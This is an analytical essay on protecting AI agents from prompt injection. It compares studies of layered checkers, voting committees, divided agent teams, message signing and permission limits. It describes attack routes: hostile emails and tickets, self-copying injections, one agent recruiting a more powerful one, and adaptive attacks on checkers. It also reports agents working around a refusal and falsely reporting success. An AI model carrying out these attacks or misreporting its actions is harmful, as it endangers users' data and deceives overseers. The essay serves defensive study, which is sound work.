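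Yang couldn't determine why the checkers overlap so much. Some actions are probably hard for any model to judge, but the estimated share of the overlap due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

### Counting equivalent independent layers

Yang converts these overlaps into a number of equivalent independent layers. Suppose each layer misses a share g of the dangerous actions. If n such layers err independently, they jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

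n = ln P / ln g

If the layers have different miss rates, g is their geometric mean, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂).

For Haiku and Opus, g is 59/560, or 0.105, and P is 29/560, or 0.052. The count is ln P / ln g = (−2.96) / (−2.25), or about 1.32. Two equally accurate checkers with identical misses would count as 1, and two with independent misses would count as 2. The rule layer and Opus count as 2.06 because they shared slightly fewer misses than independent checkers would.

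The lowest possible count can be above 1. Suppose one checker misses 10% of dangerous actions and a second misses 30%, including every action the first misses. The second checker adds nothing, so the joint miss rate is 10%, but g is √0.03, or 0.173, and the count is 1.31. Yang therefore reports the minimum alongside each count. For Haiku and Opus the minimum is 1.00, so their count of 1.32 reflects some real benefit.

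Unlike Kohli's effective votes, this count applies to a stack in which any layer can block, but it measures only how independently the layers err. Two layers that err independently and each miss half of all attacks would count as 2 but still let a quarter of the attacks through.

### When a checker passes the decision to a person

The safeguards could also send an action to a human for review. Whether this is a catch or a miss depends on what the human does, and Yang had no data on that, so the paper reports every result both ways. GPT-5.5 asked for review far more often than the others, on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% and was the most accurate checker if those reviews count as catches, but missed an unremarkable 9.8% if they count as misses.

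| Stack | Joint misses if review is a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses if review is a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | 26 | 1.47 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four checkers | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
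| Rule layer and all four checkers | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

Five of Yang's conclusions reverse depending on whether a review counts as a catch, and counting reviews favours GPT-5.5 every time. For example, GPT-5.5 blocked 13 of the 26 actions that all three Claude checkers missed and sent another 8 to a person, so its catches rise from 13 to 21 if reviews count.

If Dana were that person, she might not stop many of them, since the paid testers in Anthropic's auto mode experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. She might be more careful with an action a checker had flagged than those testers were with one request among dozens. Even so, a firm that counts every dangerous action sent for review as stopped assumes that its reviewer never makes a mistake.

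Dana's firm could buy its second checker from a different company, though in this test changing the supplier helped much less than changing the type of safeguard. GPT-5.5 paired with Opus has a slightly higher count than Haiku with Opus, but most of the difference disappears when reviews count as misses. Yang later added a checker from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which counted as between 1.26 and 1.43 layers when paired with each of the other four, about the same as two Claude models.

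### What an extra layer adds

To measure what a new safeguard adds, Yang took each possible group of three checkers and found the dangerous actions that all three missed. With reviews counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 of these actions across the four groups, and the remaining checker caught only 22. With reviews counted as catches, the rule layer caught 31 and the remaining checker caught 21.

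Making the rule layer more accurate didn't necessarily improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack's total stayed at 86 because the checkers had already caught the same actions. A crude list of 50 patterns, which alone missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, still caught 9 that had got past three checkers. A firm that chose safeguards by their individual scores would have added the extra rules and rejected the list.

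### How far do Yang's results extend?

Yang also developed the rule layer, and the same project supplied all three sets of actions. The project's developers had tuned the rules on one set and patched them whenever a case in another exposed a gap. On those two sets, the rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions. On the third, which covered areas the default rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, it missed 52.9%. Even if the two layers' errors were fully independent, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions the other missed.

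Yang also tested 558 risky pieces of shell code collected by another team. The rule layer missed 431 of them, and the three Claude checkers missed between 336 and 407 each. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rule layer and a checker scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. Pairs of checkers scored lower on both datasets. The rule layer and a checker were therefore still more independent than two checkers, but they were no longer nearly independent.

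Yang doesn't claim to have shown independence, even on the original data. Before collecting most of the final data, Yang set a limit for the strongest association that would count as negligible, and no pair clearly met it. The rule layer and GPT-5.5 had only two joint misses when reviews counted as catches, so the data for that pair are consistent with anything from a negative association to a strong positive one.

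A firm could also test one checker and end up running another. Yang requested Opus 5, but the service answered 50 of 112 batches with the older Opus 4.8. For 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had replied. The switch doesn't explain the main result, because the rule layer's errors were nearly uncorrelated with either version's errors.

The most important limit is that nobody adapted any of these actions to get past the safeguards. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules could word an action to avoid every pattern, and that an action's text can also manipulate a checker. The counts therefore measure only how often the layers make the same mistakes on a fixed list of actions.

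### Seven safeguards and an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an adaptive attacker, though on jailbreaks rather than injections. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated the test on Llama 2, from the same year. They used an automated search to try to get each model to answer 100 harmful requests. One safeguard was a checker, a separate model that classified prompts and answers. Two filters looked for unusual text, and two probes read the protected model's internal activity. A system prompt reminded the model to refuse such requests. The last safeguard ran the model on several altered copies of the prompt and used the majority result.

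They argue that earlier work confused three different questions. One is whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests answered past each safeguard, using a separate prompt for each. The correlation between safeguards in which requests got answered was 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs that didn't include the checker. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others and separate attacks tend to succeed on the same ones. No pair of safeguards stood out from that background level, so these correlations aren't evidence of a serious shared weakness.

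The joint miss formula requires knowing whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. On 800 prompts, the errors of one filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything, so both returned the model's own answers every time. Running the undefended model on the same prompts shows whether a perfect correlation has this cause. The checker, by contrast, blocked 786 of the 800 prompts.

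For the owner of a system, what matters is how many attacks get past the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole stacks directly and compared the results with a prediction from separate tests. The prediction counted a request only if the attack had beaten every safeguard individually:

| Stack | No safeguards | Best single safeguard | Predicted | Assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 74% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
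| Vicuna, six without the checker | 74% | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Llama 2, six without the checker | 15% | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Without the checker, six safeguards combined stopped fewer attacks than expected from testing each one separately. On Llama 2, the combination did no better than the best single safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, and none stopped more attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

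They attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards, but luck in the attack's search could explain much of it. With no safeguards, each run of the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests. Given that rate and the correlation of 0.62, the joint miss formula predicts that two runs would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%, of requests. So even for two safeguards that did nothing, the prediction would be about 7 points too low, because the attack would still succeed on 74%. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, attacking the safeguards separately led to an overestimate of the stack's protection.

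The checker provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, but how well it worked depended on the attack. In the first attack, 3% of attempts got past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a language model that revised its prompts after reading the replies, and 19% got past. This second attack made a median of only 24 tries per request, compared with 720 for the first, and it did worse against all six other safeguards. More effort therefore can't explain why it did better against the checker. The full stack's 2% comes from the first attack, so it isn't a safe estimate for the second.

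### The cost in false alarms

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested each safeguard on 100 harmless prompts. Vicuna alone refused 8 of them. It refused 26 with the checker and 39 with the reminder to refuse. Across the tests of single safeguards, it refused 60 different prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that had got through all of those tests.

A lucky search can't explain this gap, because nobody searched for the harmless prompts and all three repeats gave the same result. Some safeguards change what the model receives or writes, so other parts of the stack work with different text. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a test of excessive refusal. On Llama 2, which refused half of the original 100 prompts without any safeguards, the stack refused every harmless prompt in both sets.

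Compared with the checker alone, the full stack on Vicuna reduced successful attacks from 9 to 7 out of 300, which could easily be chance. But it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%, so the checker alone would have been a much better choice.

False alarms add up for an agent because one task can involve many checks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 injection detectors on the text that tools return to agents. Two of them flagged about 30% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo, the same simulated office tasks used in *The Attacker Moves Second*. If a flag stops the task, those two detectors would have stopped 69% and 60% of tasks with no attacker present. One of them, PIGuard, classified a message confirming a password change as an injection with complete confidence.

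Adding detectors stops more harmless tasks if any one detector can block. The AgentDojo tasks that Liu used have about 3.5 tool outputs each. If each detector had a 1% false alarm rate per output and the false alarms were independent, one detector would stop about 3% of these tasks, and three would stop about 10%. The best recent detector flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, so a firm can avoid most of these false alarms by choosing a good detector. But it has to test detectors on its own agent's data, because detection rates can vary widely between datasets. At a false alarm rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95% of injections in one benchmark and 2% in AgentDojo.

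False alarm rates can also change when the attacks stay the same. In one of Yang's collections, a Claude Sonnet checker wrongly flagged 6 of the 379 harmless actions. In another, where the recorded model version was the same but the cases were delivered differently, it flagged 76.

A system could reduce the drawbacks of using several detectors by not running all of them on every input. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that detectors' errors were concentrated on certain samples but weren't identical, and that no single detector was best everywhere. Its system therefore tries to predict which detectors will be reliable on each input. This could avoid some false alarms, but it also gives an attacker another component to attack.

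### Committees that vote

A majority vote should reduce false alarms without letting many more attacks through, if the models make different mistakes. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested a similar method, a weighted average of several models' scores, for Singapore's public service chatbots. The test set had 770 harmless prompts from real chatbots and 159 attacks. One small Gemini model on its own caught 87% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless prompts. Some pairs did slightly better than a single model, but adding more models often made the results worse.

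Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports much larger gains from committees. The experiment concerned models that grade answers and code, and the attacker tried to change their grades by putting text into the work. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. Results for the strongest automated attack were:

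| Judge | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

Maloyan reports that the committees of five and seven cut attack success by 47 to 55 percentage points compared with Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, the committee of seven cuts it by about 24 points. The committee of three is only 3.5 points better than Claude, well within the margin of error of about 7 points on each figure. A developer who already had Claude, the best judge, would therefore have gained little or nothing by adding two more.

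The attack also doesn't appear to have been adapted to the committee. The search algorithm targets one model, using up to 1,000 queries. Maloyan attributes the committees' success to the fact that an attack tailored to one model only partly transfers to the others. An attacker who knew about the committee could instead search for text that sways a majority, and would probably do better. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025), which first reported the experiment, lists the long-term effectiveness of defences against adaptive attackers as an open question.

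Condorcet's jury theorem can't explain the result, as Maloyan acknowledges, because the attack fools three of the five judges more than half the time. If the five judges were fooled independently at the rates in the table, the attack would fool a majority about 66% of the time, but the measured figure for a committee of five was 26.8%. The most likely reason for the difference is that each judge's own rate comes from an attack made for that judge, whereas a committee receives one text that can't be tailored to every member in the same way.

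The voting rule may also have helped. Maloyan and Namiot required at least 60% agreement for a decision, so a four-to-three vote in a committee of seven (57%) falls short. Maloyan's version of the procedure sends cases with low agreement to a person. If the experiment counted those cases as failed attacks, the 19.3% depends partly on a human reviewer, as GPT-5.5's results did in Yang's study.

Maloyan and Namiot reported that committees of different kinds of models resisted attacks significantly better than committees of similar models. But in a later thesis, Maloyan calls the evidence preliminary and says that measuring the effect requires a separate study.

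### Comparing the experiments

All of these studies suggest that safeguards' individual scores are a poor guide to how well they will work in combination. The studies' percentages aren't comparable because Yang's checkers judged a fixed list of actions, Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker searched for ways past each stack, and Maloyan's attacker targeted individual judges. The last two experiments also used models that are now several generations old.

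The checkers' error correlations in Yang's study measure something different from those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper, although Yang notes that they are about as high as the earlier paper's, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. Yang gave every safeguard the same action. Alotaibi and Ahmed now say that their earlier version compared attacks made separately for each safeguard but described the results as failures on the same inputs.

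The results on simple filters seem to disagree. Yang's text patterns were the best addition to a group of checkers, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's two text filters left attack success almost unchanged. The type of attack could explain the difference. One of those two filters blocked every prompt from an older attack that adds strange-looking text, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the adaptive search.

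Protection probably also depends on what the filter examines. An attacker can change the style of a prompt fairly freely, as long as the model still responds to it. Yang's rules examine the action itself, and a command meant to delete a database has to do that however the attacker writes it. That may make rules about actions harder to avoid, especially if they restrict what a command can do instead of looking for suspicious wording. But Yang's rules match wording, and none of these experiments tested an adaptive attacker against a stack that combined a rule layer with checkers of an agent's actions.

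## Does dividing work among several agents contain a compromise?

The members of a committee all judge the same case, so an attacker's email may reach every one of them. Developers also combine models by giving each one a separate part of a job. For example, one agent might read the mail while another decides what to do about it. This arrangement doesn't rely on voting or on the models making different mistakes. Even if every agent runs on the same model, an injection that compromises the one reading the mail can't do much harm if that agent has no dangerous tools. But agents that share a job have to exchange messages, and a compromised agent can pass the attack on in its messages.

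### A reader, a planner and a sender

Suppose the developer splits Dana's assistant into three agents. The *reader* opens emails and reports on them, and can't do anything else. The *planner* gets Dana's request and the reader's reports, and decides what to do. The *sender* can attach files and send mail, and follows the planner's instructions. The stranger's email arrives and compromises the reader.

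In one version of this design, the reader reports by filling in a form. It picks the type of query from a list of five and enters an invoice number, and an ordinary program rejects anything else. The form has no space for a new address or a request for bank statements. The planner learns only that someone has asked about a certain invoice, and tells the sender to reply with its payment status. The reader is still compromised and could enter the wrong number, so the stranger might find out whether the firm has paid somebody else's invoice, but wouldn't receive the bank statements.

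In another version, the reader writes its reports in ordinary prose, so it can report that a supplier needs the recent bank statements sent to a new address. If the developer told the planner to rely on the reader's reports, the planner will probably include sending them in its plan, and the sender will carry it out. The sender is then another confused deputy, because neither it nor the planner has read the email, and neither can tell that a stranger made the request.

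The three agents have the same jobs and the same tools in both versions. Only the form of the reader's reports is different.

### Tests of separated agents

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a similar split on an email assistant. OpenClaw is a popular open-source platform for building agents. They started with 22,899 injections from an earlier public contest and found 649 that succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. They then tried those 649 on three other designs:

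| Design | Successful attacks, out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and sender | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and sender, with structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

The attacks' success rate against the single agent was 100% by definition, because Cheng and Tsao selected the attacks that had beaten it. Some would probably have failed on a second try, which Cheng and Tsao don't report, so the improvement over the single agent is smaller than it looks. The comparison among the three other designs doesn't have this problem, and there splitting the work reduced successful attacks far more than the structured summaries did.

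Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, say the defence holds regardless of how the models behave. That is true of the reader, which had no tool for sending email, but not of the sender. Injected content got into 63.7% of the reader's summaries, and a program that looked for such content only recorded it and didn't block it. The sender therefore received some of the attacker's material and could have acted on it, but didn't. Nobody had adapted the attacks to survive being summarised, which Cheng and Tsao list as a limitation. The task was also just to summarise emails, so the sender never had to write a legitimate reply based on what a stranger had said, which Dana's assistant has to do every day.

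*AgentSys*, a system by Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), has been tested against attackers who knew its design. Its main agent creates a temporary worker for each tool call. The worker reads the tool's output and returns only the fields the main agent asked for, and a program checks their format. On the simulated office tasks of AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4o mini, this separation alone reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.5% to 56.1%.

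The full system adds a checker for risky tool calls and a step that cleans suspicious text. It cut attack success to 0.78% and restored ordinary performance to 64.4%. When an automated attacker adapted its attempts to the system, attack success rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. The system used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

One reason for the improvement is that injected text no longer stays in the main agent's memory. An ordinary agent rereads everything it has collected each time it chooses an action, so an early injection has more chances to work. Wen and colleagues found that on tasks with four tool calls, injections in the first call's output succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% in the second and 6% in the third. Discarding the worker's memory removes most of an early injection's chances to work.

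### How attacks spread between agents

In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari found that injections that copy themselves from agent to agent did better than ordinary ones in most of their scenarios. They proposed tagging each message with its source, which significantly reduced the spread when combined with other defences. Cross reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026) that OpenAI's internal testing system also found self-copying injections. Agents in a simulation copied the injection into their own emails and files, but OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation.

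An attack can spread between agents without copying itself. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested three open-source frameworks in which an *orchestrator*, which can be an agent or a program, assigns work to a team of agents. Their attacks targeted this coordination. A malicious web page got the teams to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the set-up, while earlier injection methods succeeded at most 1% of the time. The 45% to 64% range comes from the averages stated in the paper, but simple averages of its results for each model are mostly higher, from 49% to 77%. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions of both, all from 2024.

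Some of these attacks worked even though one of the agents had refused. In one trial, the coding agent wouldn't write harmful code, so the agent that reads files wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In other trials, an agent recognised the danger but reported success to the orchestrator. One agent's refusal therefore doesn't stop an attack if the other agents work around it. However, Triedman and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks on the same teams, not with the same attack on a single agent, so they didn't measure whether dividing the work made things worse.

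Models may also be less careful with requests from other agents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get 18 models to install malicious software. Seventeen did so when the instruction came from the user, 15 when it came from a retrieved document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Each test used a different application with its own system prompt, so trust in other agents may not fully explain the difference. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a model that resists malicious instructions from users or documents will also resist them from a compromised agent.

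An attack can also spread through memory. Some systems create new agents while they work, and a new agent may start with a copy of its creator's memory. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, showed that in OpenClaw this memory can carry an attacker's instructions into the new agent, which could also get more access than its task required. They confirmed that the problem also occurred with models from five other vendors, because it comes from the framework, not any particular model. If the developer of Dana's assistant created the sender this way, the sender would start with the stranger's email in its memory.

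### A case in a commercial product

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an attacker could use one agent in its Now Assist product to recruit another. He set up an account that could submit support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to submit a ticket containing an injection. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful one that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where he could read them.

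In other tests, Costello got agents to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the task. That person was an administrator, so the attack had administrator access even though a user with almost no access had written the ticket.

The default settings put agents on the same team automatically and let them find each other. ServiceNow told Costello that this was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him calling the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a tool that monitors these agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. This was a researcher's demonstration, and neither account reports that criminals have used it.

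*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) shows much the same sequence in an experimental system. An injection in public data compromised an agent that searched a database. That agent retrieved private records and led the orchestrator to have a third agent email them to the attacker. The system's access controls didn't stop the agents from retrieving the records because the person using the system was allowed to see them.

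### Six agents and 14 routes

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of defences for teams of agents. Its system uses six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Of the 14 attack routes the paper lists, three start with the user's input, four start with the output of tools, four use messages between agents, and three interfere with how the orchestrator coordinates the work.

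They wrote 50 attack texts for each route, tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the result for whichever model did worst. At first the agents' only protection was their system prompts. Four of the six agents did something outside their role in response to at least one attack. Paul and Nandy then added four defences, first separately and then together:

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
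|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning text | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limits on each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Cleaning means a program checks the format and length of everything entering or leaving an agent, and a small classifier looks for instructions hidden in data. Cleaning cut the success rate of injections through tool output from 43% to 9.5%. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, and a typical job involved 15 messages between agents. If those errors were independent, about 30% of harmless jobs would have at least one false alarm.

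Limiting each agent's tools left the agents as easy to mislead as before, and attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time. But no agent managed to use a tool outside its role, because the surrounding infrastructure enforced the limits. Such limits would stop the reader agent from sending bank statements, though they wouldn't stop a misled sender agent, since sending mail is its job.

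Paul and Nandy report that 4.2% of attacks succeeded overall with all four defences in place, down from 31.2%. The results in their table average 3.2% across the 14 routes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. More importantly, they had revised the attack texts to get past the system prompts but not the four defences, and they warn that an adaptive attacker might do better. They also didn't test a single agent on the same work, so their results compare ways to protect a team but don't show whether a developer should use a team.

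### What a signature proves

The most impressive figure in the table is the drop from 31% to 2.8% for signed messages. To sign a message, a program uses an agent's secret key to calculate a short code from the text, which the recipient's program can check against the text. A valid signature proves that someone with that agent's key sent the message and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent was working for its user when it wrote the message. In Dana's assistant, the program would sign the compromised reader's report just like any other, and the planner's program would find the signature valid. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about attacks that spread from agent to agent. Authenticating the channel isn't enough, because the compromised agent passes these attacks on through its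 normal channel.

That makes the 2.8% hard to explain. In Paul and Nandy's most successful message route, a compromised agent misleads another, and a compromised agent would normally have a valid key. They also say that signing prevents three of the four message routes. The fourth succeeded 28% of the time without signing, and if signing didn't change that, the average for the four would have been at least 7%. Perhaps the test inserted messages that no agent had signed. In that case, the result shows that signatures stop forgeries, but not that they stop a compromised agent. The paper doesn't give enough detail to settle this.

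Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the attacker does have the key. In their system, a reviewing agent had to approve each action before another agent carried it out. They replaced the reviewer with a program that approved everything. Every unsafe action went ahead even when the system required the replacement's signature, because a signature shows who approved an action, not whether the action is permitted. A separate program that compared each action with a written policy stopped all the unsafe actions.

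The first version of the policy got a perfect score partly because it copied the answers used for grading. Safin and colleagues wrote a second version without using those answers, and it also classified all 60 tasks correctly. But they also wrote the tasks' labels, so a policy for a real office would probably make more mistakes. When they instead put a fake approval in a document, the reviewer detected it and approved nothing unsafe, but it also rejected about half of the legitimate tasks. An attacker who can't steal anything from a system like this might therefore still be able to stop its work.

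A developer can require more than one signature. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool that accepts an expense claim only if two of three designated parties have signed it, so an attacker has to compromise two. This assumes that the signers are independent. If all three are agents that read the same email, one injection might compromise two of them at once.

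Zhu and colleagues also measured what models requested separately from what was carried out. When a claim lacked a valid set of signatures, two models requested the payment or other protected action in 52% and 54% of trials, but the program guarding the tool refused every time. When a compromised party had correctly signed a false claim, however, the program could let it through because it could not check the facts. In another test, Claude and Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim when it came with authenticated authority. The increase was similar for true claims, so authentication made the models more willing to act without helping them tell which claims were true.

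### Is a single agent safer?

Dividing a job can remove the context an agent needs to recognise harm. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests on single agents and teams and found the teams more vulnerable in most configurations. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. A team with an orchestrator and two specialists completed 38%, although it was also slightly better at harmless tasks. Each specialist received a small instruction, such as to fill in a form, which looked innocent without the rest of the task.

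Other teams were safer than the single agent. An orchestrator with one general-purpose helper completed 5% of the harmful browser tasks, and a team whose members could all see the whole task completed 7%. But on coding tasks, every team was less safe than the single agent. The effect also depended on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any configuration and none of the harmful coding tasks.

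These tests measured misuse rather than injection, because the user was the attacker. Hagag and colleagues also gave the teams no checkers or other dedicated safeguards. But the loss of context matters for injection too. Dana's original assistant could compare the stranger's request with Dana's own and might notice that they didn't fit. A sender that gets only an address and an attachment can't make that comparison. The critic in *PlanFlip* was supposed to make it, but often missed the problem.

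Teams of agents also cost more to run and have more connections to secure. Splitting up an agent that only reads public web pages and answers questions may add cost but little protection. Separation can help most when an agent reads strangers' mail and can also send bank statements, because a single injection is enough to use both abilities together.

### Permissions, messages and orders

Whether dividing the work contains an attack depends first on permissions. The agent that reads untrusted text shouldn't be able to do anything dangerous, and a program has to enforce this, as in Cheng and Tsao's test. Permissions should also depend on the task and not just on the person who started it. Costello's attack got as far as it did because a ticket-sorting job ran with an administrator's full access. AppOmni recommends having a person supervise powerful tools and putting agents on separate teams,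 so that a harmless agent can't call on a powerful one.

The form of the messages between agents determines how much of an attack can get through. A choice from five categories can carry very little of an attack compared with a page of prose. Structured messages don't help much if one of the fields accepts free text. Cheng and Tsao's summaries had a field for the content of the email and another for things to do, which made it easy to pass on instructions.

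*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design between a form and free prose. The agent that reads untrusted text can send the protected agent only short hints, and a detector screens each one. The paper calls this "secure-by-design", on the stated assumption that it is hard to find a short injection that gets past the detector and still works on the protected agent. This depends on how well the detector resists attack, and adaptive attackers have beaten many such checkers. A form with fixed choices doesn't need this assumption, but it can't handle queries that its designer didn't anticipate, so the planner would have to pass those to Dana.

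Containing a compromise also depends on which agents may give orders to others. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) recommends that agents treat each other's messages as limited contributions to the work, not as commands to follow without checking. In Dana's assistant, the reader should answer the planner's questions and never start a task or contact the sender. Only the planner should give the sender orders, and only for work Dana has requested.

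A system prompt can state these rules, but a compromised agent may ignore them, so the program that delivers the messages has to enforce them. Even then, the planner will base some decisions on the reader's reports, and a compromised reader can send false information in the correct form through the correct channel.

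## What protects an agent when the attacker knows the whole design?

Suppose the stranger who emailed Dana has obtained the assistant's system prompt, its source code, copies of its checkers and every rule in its rule layer. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, engineers should design for this attacker. The system prompt is no longer secret, so hiding it gives no protection, and the stranger can practise on the copied checkers until an attack gets past them. But a program that blocks attachments from being sent outside the firm will still block them after the stranger has read its code.

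Such a program needs very few secrets. The firm has to protect the mailbox password, which is a real key, and stop outsiders from changing the program, its list of approved addresses or Dana's requests. It doesn't need the model to resist injections. Designers who want a defence to still work after full disclosure usually assume that an injection will sometimes take over the model, so they limit what the model can then do.

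### Limiting permissions and isolating code

The oldest such limit is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is harder for agents than for phone apps because an agent's purpose changes with every request, whereas an app's purpose is fixed and its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. If a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, the agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs permission to write on the page. Something has to work out the new permissions, and by then the agent may have read comments from strangers. Clearing the agent's memory first would be safe, but it would lose whatever it had learned.

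Permissions also have to refer to meaningful actions. A rule about mouse clicks can't distinguish a purchase from a search. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages a browser sends to websites, because those messages show what a click would do.

Isolation means running the agent in a *sandbox*, a compartment that keeps its code away from the rest of the computer. This limits the damage from malicious code, but it doesn't stop an injection from making the agent misuse a tool it is supposed to have. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) put an agent in a compartment controlled by seL4, a small operating system kernel, and ran 249 attacks from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks three times each. When the agent had all its functions available, 48% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52% without the compartment. A sandbox wouldn't have protected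 Dana's bank statements either, because the agent has to be able to use the send tool from inside it.

### Three abilities that shouldn't meet

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses an email assistant much like Dana's as its example. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in any one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, a person should supervise any agent that needs all three, for instance by approving its actions.

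Dana's assistant has all three. To comply without supervision, the firm could let the assistant read mail and write drafts but never send them. The firm could instead let it keep the send tool and remove its access to everything private, but then it couldn't read the mailbox and wouldn't be much use.

A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of abilities "Safe", which goes too far because the rule's stated aim is only to avoid the most serious consequences of injection. An assistant that can't send anything could still tell Dana that a fake invoice is genuine. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so an agent that saves notes for later could read hostile text in one session and act on it in another.

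### When to take a tool away

Another option is to give an agent all its tools at the start and withdraw the dangerous ones when it reads something untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof-checking program to establish when this works.

For the proof, Dongol defines security by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and rule layer, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that an outsider couldn't also have learned from the imaginary one. Requiring that nothing an outsider receives depend on private data would be too strict, because a calendar assistant exists to tell people when its user is free. If the agent gives the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar doesn't break security, but one that obtains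 a password reset code does, because the imaginary agent would never send the code.

Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if, at the moment it first reads untrusted text, a program permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. This holds for any plan, and for any model in which each injection triggers a single tool call whose timing doesn't depend on the secrets or on the rule layer's responses. The order matters because an injected call can get through if the program withdraws the send tool just after the agent opens an email.

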